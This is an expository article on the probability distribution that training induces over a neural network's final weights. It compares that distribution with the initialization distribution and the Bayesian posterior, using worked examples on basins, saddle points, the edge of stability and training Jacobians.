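# The probability distribution that training induces over a neural network's final weights

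## Three distributions over the weights of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network fits a set of examples. Because the starting weights are random, and usually the order of the examples is too, two runs of the same program end at different weights. A training recipe therefore defines a probability distribution over trained networks, called the training-induced distribution and written $\mu_T$. Each run is one draw from this distribution.

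Many questions about deep learning depend on where $\mu_T$ puts its mass, including whether trained networks generalize, meaning that they perform well on examples absent from the training data, and how likely a run is to produce a network with some rare and unwelcome trait. But drawing a single sample from $\mu_T$ requires a full training run, and nobody has a formula for $\mu_T$ for networks of practical size. Theorists have often reasoned instead about a simpler distribution, either the initialization distribution $\mu_0$, from which the starting weights are drawn, or the Bayesian posterior, which is $\mu_0$ reweighted by how well each weight setting fits the training data. These three distributions can differ greatly, even for a network with a single weight.

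### From random weights to a trained network

Collect all the weights of a network into one vector $\theta$ with $p$ entries. The training loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data, for instance as an average squared difference. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving $\theta$ repeatedly a short way in the direction in which $L$ falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use a step that amounts to

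$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\cdot\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in I_t}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Here $I_t$ is the random batch at step $t$, which holds $b$ examples on average, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step.

The first vector, $\theta_0$, comes from $\mu_0$. Practitioners usually draw each entry independently from a Gaussian or uniform distribution centred on zero. In the common Kaiming scheme, the standard deviation of a weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps signals at about the same size however wide the layers are.

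A recipe also needs a stopping rule, often a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data). In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) instead stopped each run after the first epoch in which the network classified every training example correctly, and discarded runs that hit an iteration limit first. This produces a different distribution because it includes only successful runs. Neither rule guarantees a stationary distribution, one that further steps of SGD would leave unchanged.

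Modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than the data can determine, so successful training runs can end at different weights. For example, a network with 10,000 weights that must match one exact output value for each of 1,000 examples has to satisfy 1,000 equations in 10,000 unknowns. The solutions, if any exist, generally form a 9,000-dimensional surface. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of these solutions generalize well and others do not. They all have the same training loss, so anything that favours one over another must come from somewhere else.

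### A training run as a map

Fix the recipe, and the outcome of a run depends on two random inputs. One is the starting vector $\theta_0$. The other, written $\omega$, collects every remaining random choice: the order of the data, random alterations of the training examples (data augmentation), and the random switching-off of units during training that practitioners call dropout. A run is then a map

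$$\theta_{\text{final}} = T(\theta_0, \omega),$$

and $T$ itself involves no chance at all.

The pushforward of a distribution $\mu$ by a map $g$, written $g_\#\mu$, is the distribution of $g(x)$ when $x$ is drawn from $\mu$. *Transport Analysis of Infinitely Deep Neural Network* (2016) defines it formally as $(g_\#\mu)(B) = \mu(g^{-1}(B))$, which means that the probability of landing in a set $B$ is the total probability of the inputs that $g$ sends into $B$. For example, suppose $g$ maps the roll of a fair die to its remainder after division by 4. The remainders 1 and 2 each have probability 1/3, and 0 and 3 each have probability 1/6. The output isn't uniform, even though the input is, because $g$ sends more faces to some remainders than to others.

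The training-induced distribution is the pushforward of the joint distribution of $\theta_0$ and $\omega$ by the map $T$. With $\nu$ for the distribution of $\omega$, and with the two inputs independent,

$$\mu_T = T_\#(\mu_0 \otimes \nu), \qquad \mu_T(B) = \Pr[\,T(\theta_0,\omega)\in B\,].$$

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the same distribution but index it by the dataset, because they study how deleting training examples changes it. In one small regression task, removing a certain example changed the average prediction at a test point only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs. Changing the data, architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule or stopping time gives a new $\mu_T$. With zero training steps, $\mu_T$ is $\mu_0$. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, likewise uses "training configuration"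 to mean everything except the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run.

When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, without augmentation or dropout, $\mu_T$ does not depend on $\omega$ and is the pushforward of $\mu_0$ alone. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) works in this setting. On real hardware, fixing the seed may not remove all randomness, because software libraries for graphics processors run some low-level operations nondeterministically to gain speed. For cuDNN, a widely used library of this kind, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that turning this behaviour off reduces speed by roughly 15% and that the behaviour cannot be seeded. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor gave identical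 predictions once the experimenters had removed all randomness from the algorithm. On a graphics processor, the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps. The definition of $\mu_T$ still holds, since $\omega$ can include hardware noise, but on many machines the same seed can produce different networks.

### The posterior, and guess and check

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the prior distribution reweighted by the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, then normalized. Many training losses are negative log-likelihoods, up to a constant. For these, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write the posterior density as proportional to $\rho(\theta)\exp(-L(\theta))$, where $\rho$ is the density of the prior, here $\mu_0$. The posterior depends on the prior and, through $L$, on the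 architecture and the data, but not on the optimizer, learning rate or stopping time.

A cruder version is often easier to handle. Let $S$ be the set of weight settings that fit the training data, give every setting in $S$ likelihood 1, and give the rest likelihood 0. The posterior is then $\mu_0$ restricted to $S$ and rescaled:

$$\pi(B) = \frac{\mu_0(B\cap S)}{\mu_0(S)}.$$

Guess and check samples from $\pi$ by drawing weights from $\mu_0$ repeatedly until some fit the training data. If each guess fits with probability $q=\mu_0(S)$, the probability of $k$ misses followed by a hit inside $B$ is $(1-q)^k\mu_0(B\cap S)$. Summing over all $k$ gives $\mu_0(B\cap S)/q$, which is $\pi(B)$. The average number of guesses is $1/q$, so the method is mostly used in theory and small experiments. Alexander and colleagues use a slightly looser test, accepting any weights with training loss below a threshold.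 Some slack of this kind is hard to avoid under a squared loss, because a random draw will normally match real-valued targets exactly with probability zero.

The formula for $\pi$ implies that the posterior can put mass only where $\mu_0$ does, but training can move weights elsewhere. For example, if the starting weights are uniform on a box, as in the Kaiming uniform scheme, and training moves some of them outside it, then $\mu_T$ gives positive probability to a region where the posterior is exactly zero. A Gaussian prior has positive density everywhere, so the difference in that case is one of degree, though it can be very large.

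### Two basins on a line

In a simple example, a network has a single weight, initialized uniformly at random on $[0,1]$. The loss has two valleys separated by a ridge at 0.8. Each valley has a flat floor, where the loss is low enough to count as fitting the data, with slopes on both sides. Valley A runs from 0 to 0.8 and has a floor 0.02 wide, while valley B runs from 0.8 to 1 and has a floor 0.06 wide.

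Gradient descent goes downhill and never crosses the ridge, so every start in $[0,0.8)$ ends on the floor of A, and gradient descent ends in A with probability 0.8. Guess and check accepts a draw only if it falls on a floor. The floors are 0.08 wide in total and A's is 0.02 wide, so guess and check ends in A with probability $0.02/0.08 = 0.25$. It needs 12.5 guesses on average.

| Distribution | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of low loss |
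|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization, $\mu_0$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Training-induced, $\mu_T$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Posterior for a fit, $\pi$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The posterior probability of B is three in four, but training produces B only one time in five, so the posterior predicts the outcome of training poorly.

The interval $[0,0.8)$ is the basin of attraction of A's floor, meaning the set of starting weights from which training ends there. For gradient descent without noise, the probability of an outcome is the $\mu_0$-probability of its basin of attraction. For guess and check, it is proportional to the $\mu_0$-probability of the floor, the low-loss volume. The two methods agree if and only if every floor takes up the same fraction of its basin. In the example, the fractions are 0.025 for A and 0.3 for B, and this difference accounts for the whole discrepancy. Much of the argument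 over whether the posterior can be used in place of $\mu_T$ is about whether these fractions are roughly equal in real networks, which the definitions do not guarantee.

The word "basin" is ambiguous, because some authors use it for the low-loss region itself. Scherlis and Belrose quote earlier work that does so, and in a footnote they distinguish the uniformly low-loss region from the whole region that flows towards it. With SGD, the same start can end in A or in B depending on $\omega$, so the basin is no longer a set with a sharp edge. Each start $\theta_0$ has a probability $h_A(\theta_0)$ of ending in A, and $\mu_T(A)$ is the average of $h_A$ over $\mu_0$.

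The distributions also differ within a single valley. Suppose A's floor occupies $[0.39, 0.41]$, and gradient descent takes very small steps and halts as soon as it reaches low loss. Runs that start to the left of the floor stop at its left edge, and runs that start to the right stop at its right edge, each with probability 0.39. Only the runs that start on the floor, with probability 0.02, are spread along it. The posterior is uniform across the floor.

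Changing $\mu_0$ changes both answers, by different amounts. If the starts are instead uniform on $[0.7,1]$, gradient descent ends in A with probability 1/3, because runs that start between 0.7 and 0.8 still roll down into it. Guess and check never ends in A, because the new $\mu_0$ gives A's floor no probability.

### Distributions over weights and over functions

So far the outcomes have been weight settings. Usually people care more about what a network does than about the numbers inside it, and very different numbers can do the same thing. The link between the two is the parameter-function map $\mathcal{M}$, which takes a weight setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with it. Mingard and colleagues build their whole comparison on this map. Each distribution over weights has a pushforward by $\mathcal{M}$, which is a distribution over functions. For $\mu_0$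 it is the probability

$$P(f) = \mu_0(\{\theta : \mathcal{M}(\theta) = f\})$$

that an untrained network computes $f$. Pushing the posterior forward gives the Bayesian probability of $f$ given the training data, and pushing $\mu_T$ forward gives the probability that training finds $f$.

The map from weights to functions is very far from one-to-one. It turns a uniform distribution over weights into a non-uniform distribution over functions, much as division by 4 did with the rolls of the die. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes early evidence for this, published in 2019 by Valle-Pérez and colleagues and by De Palma and colleagues.

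Permutation symmetry is the simplest reason why many weight settings give the same function. If two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) swap places, along with their incoming weights, biases (the constants they add to their inputs) and outgoing weights, the function stays the same because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A hidden layer of 64 units has $64!$ orderings, about $1.3\times10^{89}$, and if the network's units all differ, each ordering is a different point in weight space. A second hidden layer of the same size squares that number.

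Training preserves this symmetry in distribution. At initialization the weights are exchangeable, which means that reordering the units doesn't change the weights' joint distribution. As *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) argues, if the units are reordered at initialization, the same gradient steps lead to the same final weights, reordered in the same way. So $\mu_T$ gives equal density to all $64!$ reordered versions of every trained network.

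The mean of $\mu_T$ is therefore useless as a summary. Averaged over all possible runs, each of the 64 units has the same incoming weights as every other, so the "average network" has 64 copies of one unit. Distances between runs are also misleading, since two runs may end far apart only because their units are in a different order. For this reason, *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* measures the distance between two networks after searching for the reordering that brings them closest.

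Other redundancies are continuous. A ReLU unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Unlike a reordering, this rescaling changes the density under $\mu_0$. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network without biases that learns a linear target from Gaussian inputs, one example at a time. A linear function needs ReLU units facing in two opposite directions, but the network may have any number of units, and infinitely many settings of the weights represent the target exactly. The paper proves that SGD from a small enough initialization brings every unit arbitrarily close to one of the two directions and makes the error arbitrarily small. How much each unit contributes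 to the output still depends on the initialization. The distribution over weights therefore stays spread out, even though nearly all the mass of the distribution over functions is close to a single function.

Agreement between two distributions over functions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement over weights. In the two-valley example, suppose that A's floor and B's floor compute the same function. Gradient descent and guess and check then agree perfectly over functions but still differ over weights, at 0.8 against 0.25. Experiments on real networks almost always compare functions, and coarse versions of them. Mingard and colleagues defined a function as the string of labels a network gives to a fixed test set, because otherwise no function would ever occur twice. They then trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each string occurred.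 The close correlation they report between SGD and the posterior is between these counts and estimates of the posterior probability of the same strings, so it doesn't show where in weight space the networks were.

### The distribution over neurons in mean-field theory

The phrase "the distribution of the weights" has a different meaning in mean-field theory, which studies very wide networks with one hidden layer. There it refers to a distribution over the neurons (the hidden units) inside one network, and the theory describes how training changes that distribution.

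The survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) expresses the output of a network with one hidden layer as an average over its $n$ hidden neurons, each with its own small vector $x_i$ of incoming and outgoing weights. The order of the neurons makes no difference, so the network can be described by the histogram of the $x_i$, a probability measure with mass $1/n$ at each. This measure involves no randomness, since a single trained network with fixed weights has such a histogram.

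In *Collective evolution of weights in wide neural networks*, Yarotsky (2018) writes $P(\mathbf{W},t)$ for the density of the full weight vector at time $t$ and $p(\mathbf{w},t)$ for the density of one neuron's weights. For a network with 10 inputs and 64 hidden neurons, in which each neuron has 10 incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, $P$ is a density on a 768-dimensional space and $p$ is a density on a 12-dimensional space. A finished training run gives one sample from $P$ and 64 points for estimating $p$.

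At initialization the neurons are independent, and $P$ is a product of 64 copies of $p$. Training makes them dependent, because the gradient for each neuron depends on the error of the whole network and so on all the other neurons. Yarotsky recovers the product form only as an approximation, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. In that limit $p$ no longer varies randomly from run to run. *Low-loss connection of weight vectors* (2020) uses the consequence that two wide networks that start from separate random draws end up with approximately the same distribution of neurons. Here $p$ has to describe the neurons within one network, since a single run does not have a distribution over runs.

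The two densities are also easy to confuse because both obey a transport equation, the kind that describes a fluid carried along by a current. For the distribution over runs under gradient descent without noise, the loss fixes the current, and separate runs do not affect one another. In mean-field theory, the neurons of one network interact, so the current depends on $p$ itself and the equation is nonlinear. Applying results about one density to the other therefore requires care. For example, Peyré presents a theorem of Chizat and Bach on two-layer ReLU networks: if the initial distribution has a density and the mean-field flow converges, it converges to a global minimum of the training loss. This theorem is about one infinitely wide network, though mistaking the initial distribution for $\mu_0$ would make it seem to be about the fraction of training runs that succeed.

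## How gradient descent reshapes the initial distribution

When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, $\mu_T$ is the pushforward of $\mu_0$ alone, and an exact formula gives the effect of each step on the probability density. Training concentrates probability in directions where the loss curves upwards, spreads it out where the loss curves downwards, and leaves the spread unchanged where the loss is flat. In the small networks where researchers have measured this effect, training barely changes the spread in most directions.

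### The change in density at each step

One step of gradient descent is the map $G(\theta)=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$. Take a tiny ball of weight vectors around $\theta$. The step sends it to a tiny ellipsoid around $G(\theta)$, whose volume differs from the ball's by the factor $|\det DG(\theta)|$. Here $DG$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old ones. The ellipsoid holds the same probability as the ball, because every point of the ball moves into it. If the volume halves, the density must double. In general,

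$$\rho_{t+1}(G(\theta))=\frac{\rho_t(\theta)}{|\det DG(\theta)|},\qquad DG(\theta)=I-\eta H(\theta).$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in perpendicular directions, and $\det(I-\eta H)$ is the product of the factors $1-\eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step halves distances along a direction of curvature 5, which doubles the density. Along a direction of curvature $-5$, as on a hilltop, the step stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, which reduces the density by a third.

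Over $N$ steps the logarithms add up:

$$\log\rho_N(\theta_N)=\log\rho_0(\theta_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\log|\det(I-\eta H(\theta_t))|.$$

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams used this sum in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (2015) to track the entropy of the distribution over weights. Entropy is the average of $-\log\rho$ and measures how spread out the distribution is. They observed that gradient descent can collapse the distribution into "low-entropy filaments", which in some directions are orders of magnitude thinner than the posterior.

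The formula assumes that no two starting points land in the same place. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that this holds if $\eta<1/K$ and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most $K$ times their distance. If one step took $\theta$ and $\theta'$ to the same point, then $\theta-\theta'$ would equal $\eta(\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta'))$. But the length of the latter is at most $\eta K\|\theta-\theta'\|$, which is less than $\|\theta-\theta'\|$ unless $\theta=\theta'$, so the starting points must be the same.

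With larger steps, $G$ can send several starting points to the same point, and the density there is the sum of their contributions. A density still exists if the determinant vanishes only on a set of zero volume. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) proves that, for any twice continuously differentiable loss, almost every learning rate meets this condition. For a fixed $\theta$, the determinant of $I-\eta H(\theta)$ is a polynomial in $\eta$ that equals 1 at $\eta=0$, so only finitely many learning rates make it vanish. Averaging over all $\theta$ then gives the result for almost every $\eta$. The smoothness condition excludes most ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks.

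### Gradient flow and the continuity equation

If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, the smooth motion $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$. One unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps. For small $\eta$, $\log\det(I-\eta H)$ is approximately $-\eta$ times the sum of the curvatures. That sum is the Laplacian $\Delta L$, so the density around a moving run obeys

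$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\rho_t(\theta(t))=\Delta L(\theta(t)).$$

To find the change at a fixed place in weight space, expand the left side with the chain rule. It equals $(\partial_t\rho_t-\nabla\rho_t\cdot\nabla L)/\rho_t$. Multiplying by $\rho_t$ and rearranging gives the continuity equation:

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\rho_t\cdot\nabla L+\rho_t\,\Delta L=\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla L).$$

This is the transport equation for the distribution over runs, with velocity $-\nabla L$. It expresses conservation of probability. Saragih and colleagues derive it for losses with a continuous gradient, assuming the weights stay inside a bounded region.

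### A loss with curvatures 10, 1 and 0

Suppose a model has three weights, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the loss $L=\tfrac12(10x^2+y^2)$, which does not depend on $z$. All three start from a standard Gaussian. Under gradient flow, $x$ shrinks as $e^{-10t}$ and $y$ as $e^{-t}$, while $z$ stays fixed. The distribution remains Gaussian, and a weight with curvature $\lambda$ has variance $e^{-2\lambda t}$ at time $t$.

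The posterior with likelihood $\exp(-L)$ is also Gaussian. Multiplying the prior $\exp(-\tfrac12x^2)$ by the likelihood $\exp(-\tfrac12\cdot10x^2)$ gives $\exp(-\tfrac12\cdot11x^2)$, so the variance of $x$ is 1/11. For a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, the variance is $1/(1+\lambda)$.

| Weight | Curvature | Variance at the start | Variance after gradient flow to time 1 | Variance under the posterior |
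|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 1 | $e^{-20}\approx2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $1/11\approx0.091$ |
| $y$ | 1 | 1 | $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ | $1/2$ |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variance after training is about 44 million times smaller than the posterior variance in the steepest direction and equal to it in the flat direction. No earlier stopping time removes the mismatch, because the variance of $x$ reaches its posterior value at time 0.12 and the variance of $y$ at time 0.35. Under gradient flow, variance falls exponentially in $\lambda$, but posterior variance falls only in proportion to $1/(1+\lambda)$.

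Scherlis and Belrose draw a similar conclusion for SGD and other popular optimizers. They argue that the density training produces within a basin is not the Bayesian one when the basin's curvature varies by direction. Their argument leaves open whether the total probability of each basin matches the Bayesian value.

### Long training and the loss of a density

At any finite time, the distribution in the example has a density in three dimensions. As training continues, $x$ and $y$ tend to zero, and all the probability ends up on the line $x=y=0$. A line has no volume, so no density in weight space can describe the limit. The entropy goes to minus infinity, as Maclaurin and colleagues point out for converging runs in general. Along the line, the distribution is still Gaussian in $z$.

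The same happens in overparameterized networks, whose solutions generally form a lower-dimensional surface. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) cites a proof of this by Cooper for wide networks with a smooth activation function. If every run converges to this surface, the limit of $\mu_T$ puts probability one on a set of zero volume. The posterior with likelihood $\exp(-L)$ gives that set probability zero whenever the prior has a density. We can therefore compare the two by a ratio of densities only for runs that stop early, or for coarser outcomes such as which region a run ends in.

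With a classification loss such as cross-entropy, the weights may not converge to a finite limit. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can often lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs, so the weights keep growing.

The initial weights eventually stop mattering if the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some $m>0$ in every direction at every point. The distance between two runs of gradient flow then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$, so all runs converge to the same minimum and $\mu_T$ collapses to a single point as $T$ grows. Ordinary convexity isn't enough, because the three-weight loss is convex and every run reaches its lowest possible value, but the final $z$ still equals the initial $z$. Likewise, in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent keeps the part of the initial weights that doesn't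 affect predictions on the training data, though that part can still change predictions on new inputs.

### Saddle points

The loss of a network with hidden layers is generally not convex. Besides minima, it has saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent that starts exactly on a saddle never moves, so one might expect some runs to end at saddles.

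Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht showed that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle, which is a point with zero gradient where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Their theorem requires a twice continuously differentiable loss, a gradient with Lipschitz constant $K$, a constant learning rate below $1/K$ and a starting distribution with a density. If there are also at most countably many saddles, all of them strict, and the run converges, it converges to a local minimum with probability one.

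Lee and colleagues use the function $f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12y^2$ to illustrate why gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle. The function has minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a saddle at the origin. A run that starts on the $x$-axis converges to the saddle. For any other start near the axis, each step multiplies $y$ by about $1+\eta$, so the run eventually moves away from the saddle. The $x$-axis has zero area, so a random start lands on it with probability zero.

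The general proof starts near a strict saddle, where the centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that all points whose runs stay nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than weight space. A run that converges to the saddle must be on this surface after some number of steps $k$, so its starting point lies in the set that $G^k$ maps into the surface. Since $G$ has a smooth inverse when $\eta<1/K$, each such set has zero volume, and so does their union over all $k$. The condition $\eta<1/K$, which makes the change-of-variables formula work, therefore also keeps probability from accumulating on strict saddles.

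Later work weakened the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers saddles that are not isolated, which matters for neural networks because rescaling symmetries turn single points into continuous families. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) extend the argument to related optimizers, such as coordinate descent and mirror descent, in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*. Learning rates usually change during training, and *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) covers schedules in which they tend to zero. Musat and Boumal drop the Lipschitz condition and prove avoidance for almost every constant learning rate. They show why "almost" is needed by constructing a function that equals $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ outside a circle of radius 2 but has a strict saddle at the origin. With a learning rate of exactly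 1, gradient descent started anywhere outside the circle reaches the saddle in one step.

Two limitations matter more for neural networks. The first is that the theorem covers only strict saddles, which have a direction of negative curvature. Musat and Boumal give the example of $f(x)=x^3$, which is flat at zero but has no negative curvature there. With a small learning rate, gradient descent converges to zero from a whole interval of positive starting points, so a random start can get stuck with positive probability. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, found large sets of non-strict saddles in deep linear networks, where each unit passes on its weighted input unchanged. This alone doesn't mean that gradient descent converges to those saddles.

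The other limitation is that escaping a saddle can take many steps. In the two-minima example, a run with a learning rate of 0.1 that starts at $y=10^{-6}$ needs about 145 steps before $y$ is of order one. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shows that the delay can be exponentially long even with fairly natural random starts and well-behaved functions, and that adding random perturbations reduces it to polynomial time. After a fixed number of steps, $\mu_T$ can therefore still have much of its mass near saddles. Saddle avoidance also does not determine how the runs divide among the minima, which depends on the probability of each basin of attraction.

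### Large steps and the edge of stability

Gradient flow describes gradient descent well only while the steps are small relative to the curvature. In a direction of constant curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. For the weight $x$ above, with curvature 10, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0, so every run reaches $x=0$ in one step. At 0.2 the factor is $-1$ and $x$ jumps back and forth forever, and at 0.25 it is $-1.5$ and $x$ diverges. Gradient descent on a quadratic is therefore stable only if every curvature is below $2/\eta$.

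Successful training usually does not keep the largest curvature, the sharpness, below that threshold. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) presents a vision transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100. The sharpness rises to this value, the weights begin to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the loss goes up. Then the sharpness drops and the loss comes back down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovers around 100 while the loss falls unevenly. This regime is typical of gradient descent in deep learning. Cohen, Kaur, Li, Kolter and Talwalkar described it in 2021 and named it the edge of stability.

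Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2023 why such runs don't diverge. Let $w$ be the point where the weights would be without the oscillation, $u$ the sharpest direction, $a$ the current displacement along it, and $S$ the sharpness. Then

$$\nabla L(w+au)\approx\nabla L(w)+a\,S(w)\,u+\tfrac12a^2\,\nabla S(w).$$

The middle term drives the oscillation. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so each step against the gradient also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger oscillations reduce the sharpness faster. Once the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillations shrink.

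Gradient descent follows gradient flow closely until the run reaches the edge of stability, where the two paths separate. After that, the continuity equation with velocity $-\nabla L$ no longer moves the probability along the paths that gradient descent takes. The step-by-step density formula remains exact but becomes harder to use, because the sharpness passes $1/\eta$ as it rises towards $2/\eta$. At $1/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is zero and the map can fold.

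Cohen and his collaborators have proposed a replacement for gradient flow, called the central flow, which averages out the oscillations. With one unstable direction it is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\langle-\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2},$$

where time counts steps and $\sigma^2$, the variance of the oscillation, takes the value that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. Cohen calls the derivation non-rigorous but reports accurate numerical predictions on real networks. Using this velocity in the continuity equation would give a distribution of smoothed paths, without the oscillations around them. Often several directions are unstable at once and the exact motion is chaotic.

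The learning rate also affects which solutions can receive any probability. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar study a network with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(1-xy)^2$. Its minima form the hyperbola $xy=1$, where the sharpness is $x^2+y^2$, which is at least 2. If the learning rate exceeds 1, every minimum is unstable, and gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost no starting point. At a learning rate of 0.4, only minima with $x^2+y^2\le5$ are stable. On the positive branch, these have $x$ between about 0.46 and 2.19.

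Gradient flow can converge to minima that are too sharp for gradient descent. It conserves $x^2-y^2$ in this model, so a run from $(4,\,0.1)$ ends near $(4.01,\,0.25)$, where the sharpness is about 16. Gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.4 has zero probability of converging to a minimum that sharp. More generally, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that for linear networks above some critical learning rate, the set of initial weights from which gradient descent converges to a minimum has zero volume. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

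### The derivative of a whole training run

The Jacobian $J$ of a complete run is the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. For plain gradient descent, it is the product of the matrices $I-\eta H(\theta_t)$ over all steps. If only one starting point leads to the final weights, their density is $\rho_N(\theta_N)=\rho_0(\theta_0)/|\det J|$. Training turns a tiny ball of starting points into an ellipsoid, and the singular values of $J$ are the factors by which its axes stretch or shrink. In the three-weight example, they are $e^{-10}$, $e^{-1}$ and 1.

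Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, computed this matrix for a real but very small network. It had 4,810 weights and one hidden layer of 64 units, and it classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained it for 25 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero, using SGD with momentum, a variant that carries part of each step into the next. Differentiating through a run treats the order of the data as fixed, so the matrix does not capture the randomness of minibatches.

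About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to one. In these directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, a small change to the starting weights kept almost the same size and direction through training. About 500 singular values were well above one, some by orders of magnitude, so training amplified small changes in those directions. Gradient descent on a convex loss never does this at a stable learning rate. About 750 were below one, and in those directions training shrank small changes.

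A Jacobian describes only infinitesimal changes, so Belrose and Scherlis also retrained the network from starting points shifted by 0.001 to 1,000. Along a typical bulk direction, the final weights moved almost exactly as the Jacobian predicted over the whole range. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the prediction broke down for shifts between 0.1 and 1. So $\mu_T$ should have nearly the same spread as $\mu_0$ in the bulk. The amplified directions are much harder to describe, because a single Jacobian is valid there only close to one starting point.

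Older evidence also suggests that much of the initial weight configuration survives training. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) set some starting weights to zero so that the weight matrix showed the letter "a". In a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs. With 256 units per layer, training eventually became unstable and the letter disappeared. This experiment measures how far the weights move, whereas a singular value near one means only that nearby starting points stay about as far apart as they began, however far they move.

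When Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights along the bulk directions, the outputs on held-out digits barely changed, while moves along the amplified or shrinking directions had a noticeable effect. On images of pure noise, however, the bulk directions mattered about as much as the others, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was no longer dramatically smaller. Two networks that differ only in the bulk can therefore agree on normal inputs but disagree on strange ones, and which one training produces depends mostly on the initial draw of weights.

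A plausible cause is that, on the training data, changing these weights does little to reduce the loss. If a pixel is blank in every training image, for example, its 64 outgoing weights never receive a gradient, and they contribute 64 singular values of exactly one. It would take about 47 such pixels out of 64 to account for the whole bulk, so most of it must come from subtler regularities in the images. Consistent with this, Belrose and Scherlis found that a network trained on noise images had hardly any bulk. They also found that the network learned about as well as usual when they excluded the bulk from training, but made no progress when they restricted training to the bulk, unless they enlarged the subspace to about 4,000 dimensions.

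The bulk was similar across seeds and with shuffled labels. Some overlap is unavoidable, since two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space must share at least 1,190 dimensions. But the subspaces from different seeds were much closer to each other than to random subspaces of the same size. The architecture and the input images therefore largely determine the directions in which training leaves the weights unchanged.

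All these experiments on directions used one small architecture and one dataset. Belrose and Scherlis repeated only the singular value calculation on a larger network, a version of the image classifier LeNet-5 with 61,706 weights. They trained it for three epochs with the Adam optimizer, and most of the singular values were again very close to one.

### The cost of the direct calculation

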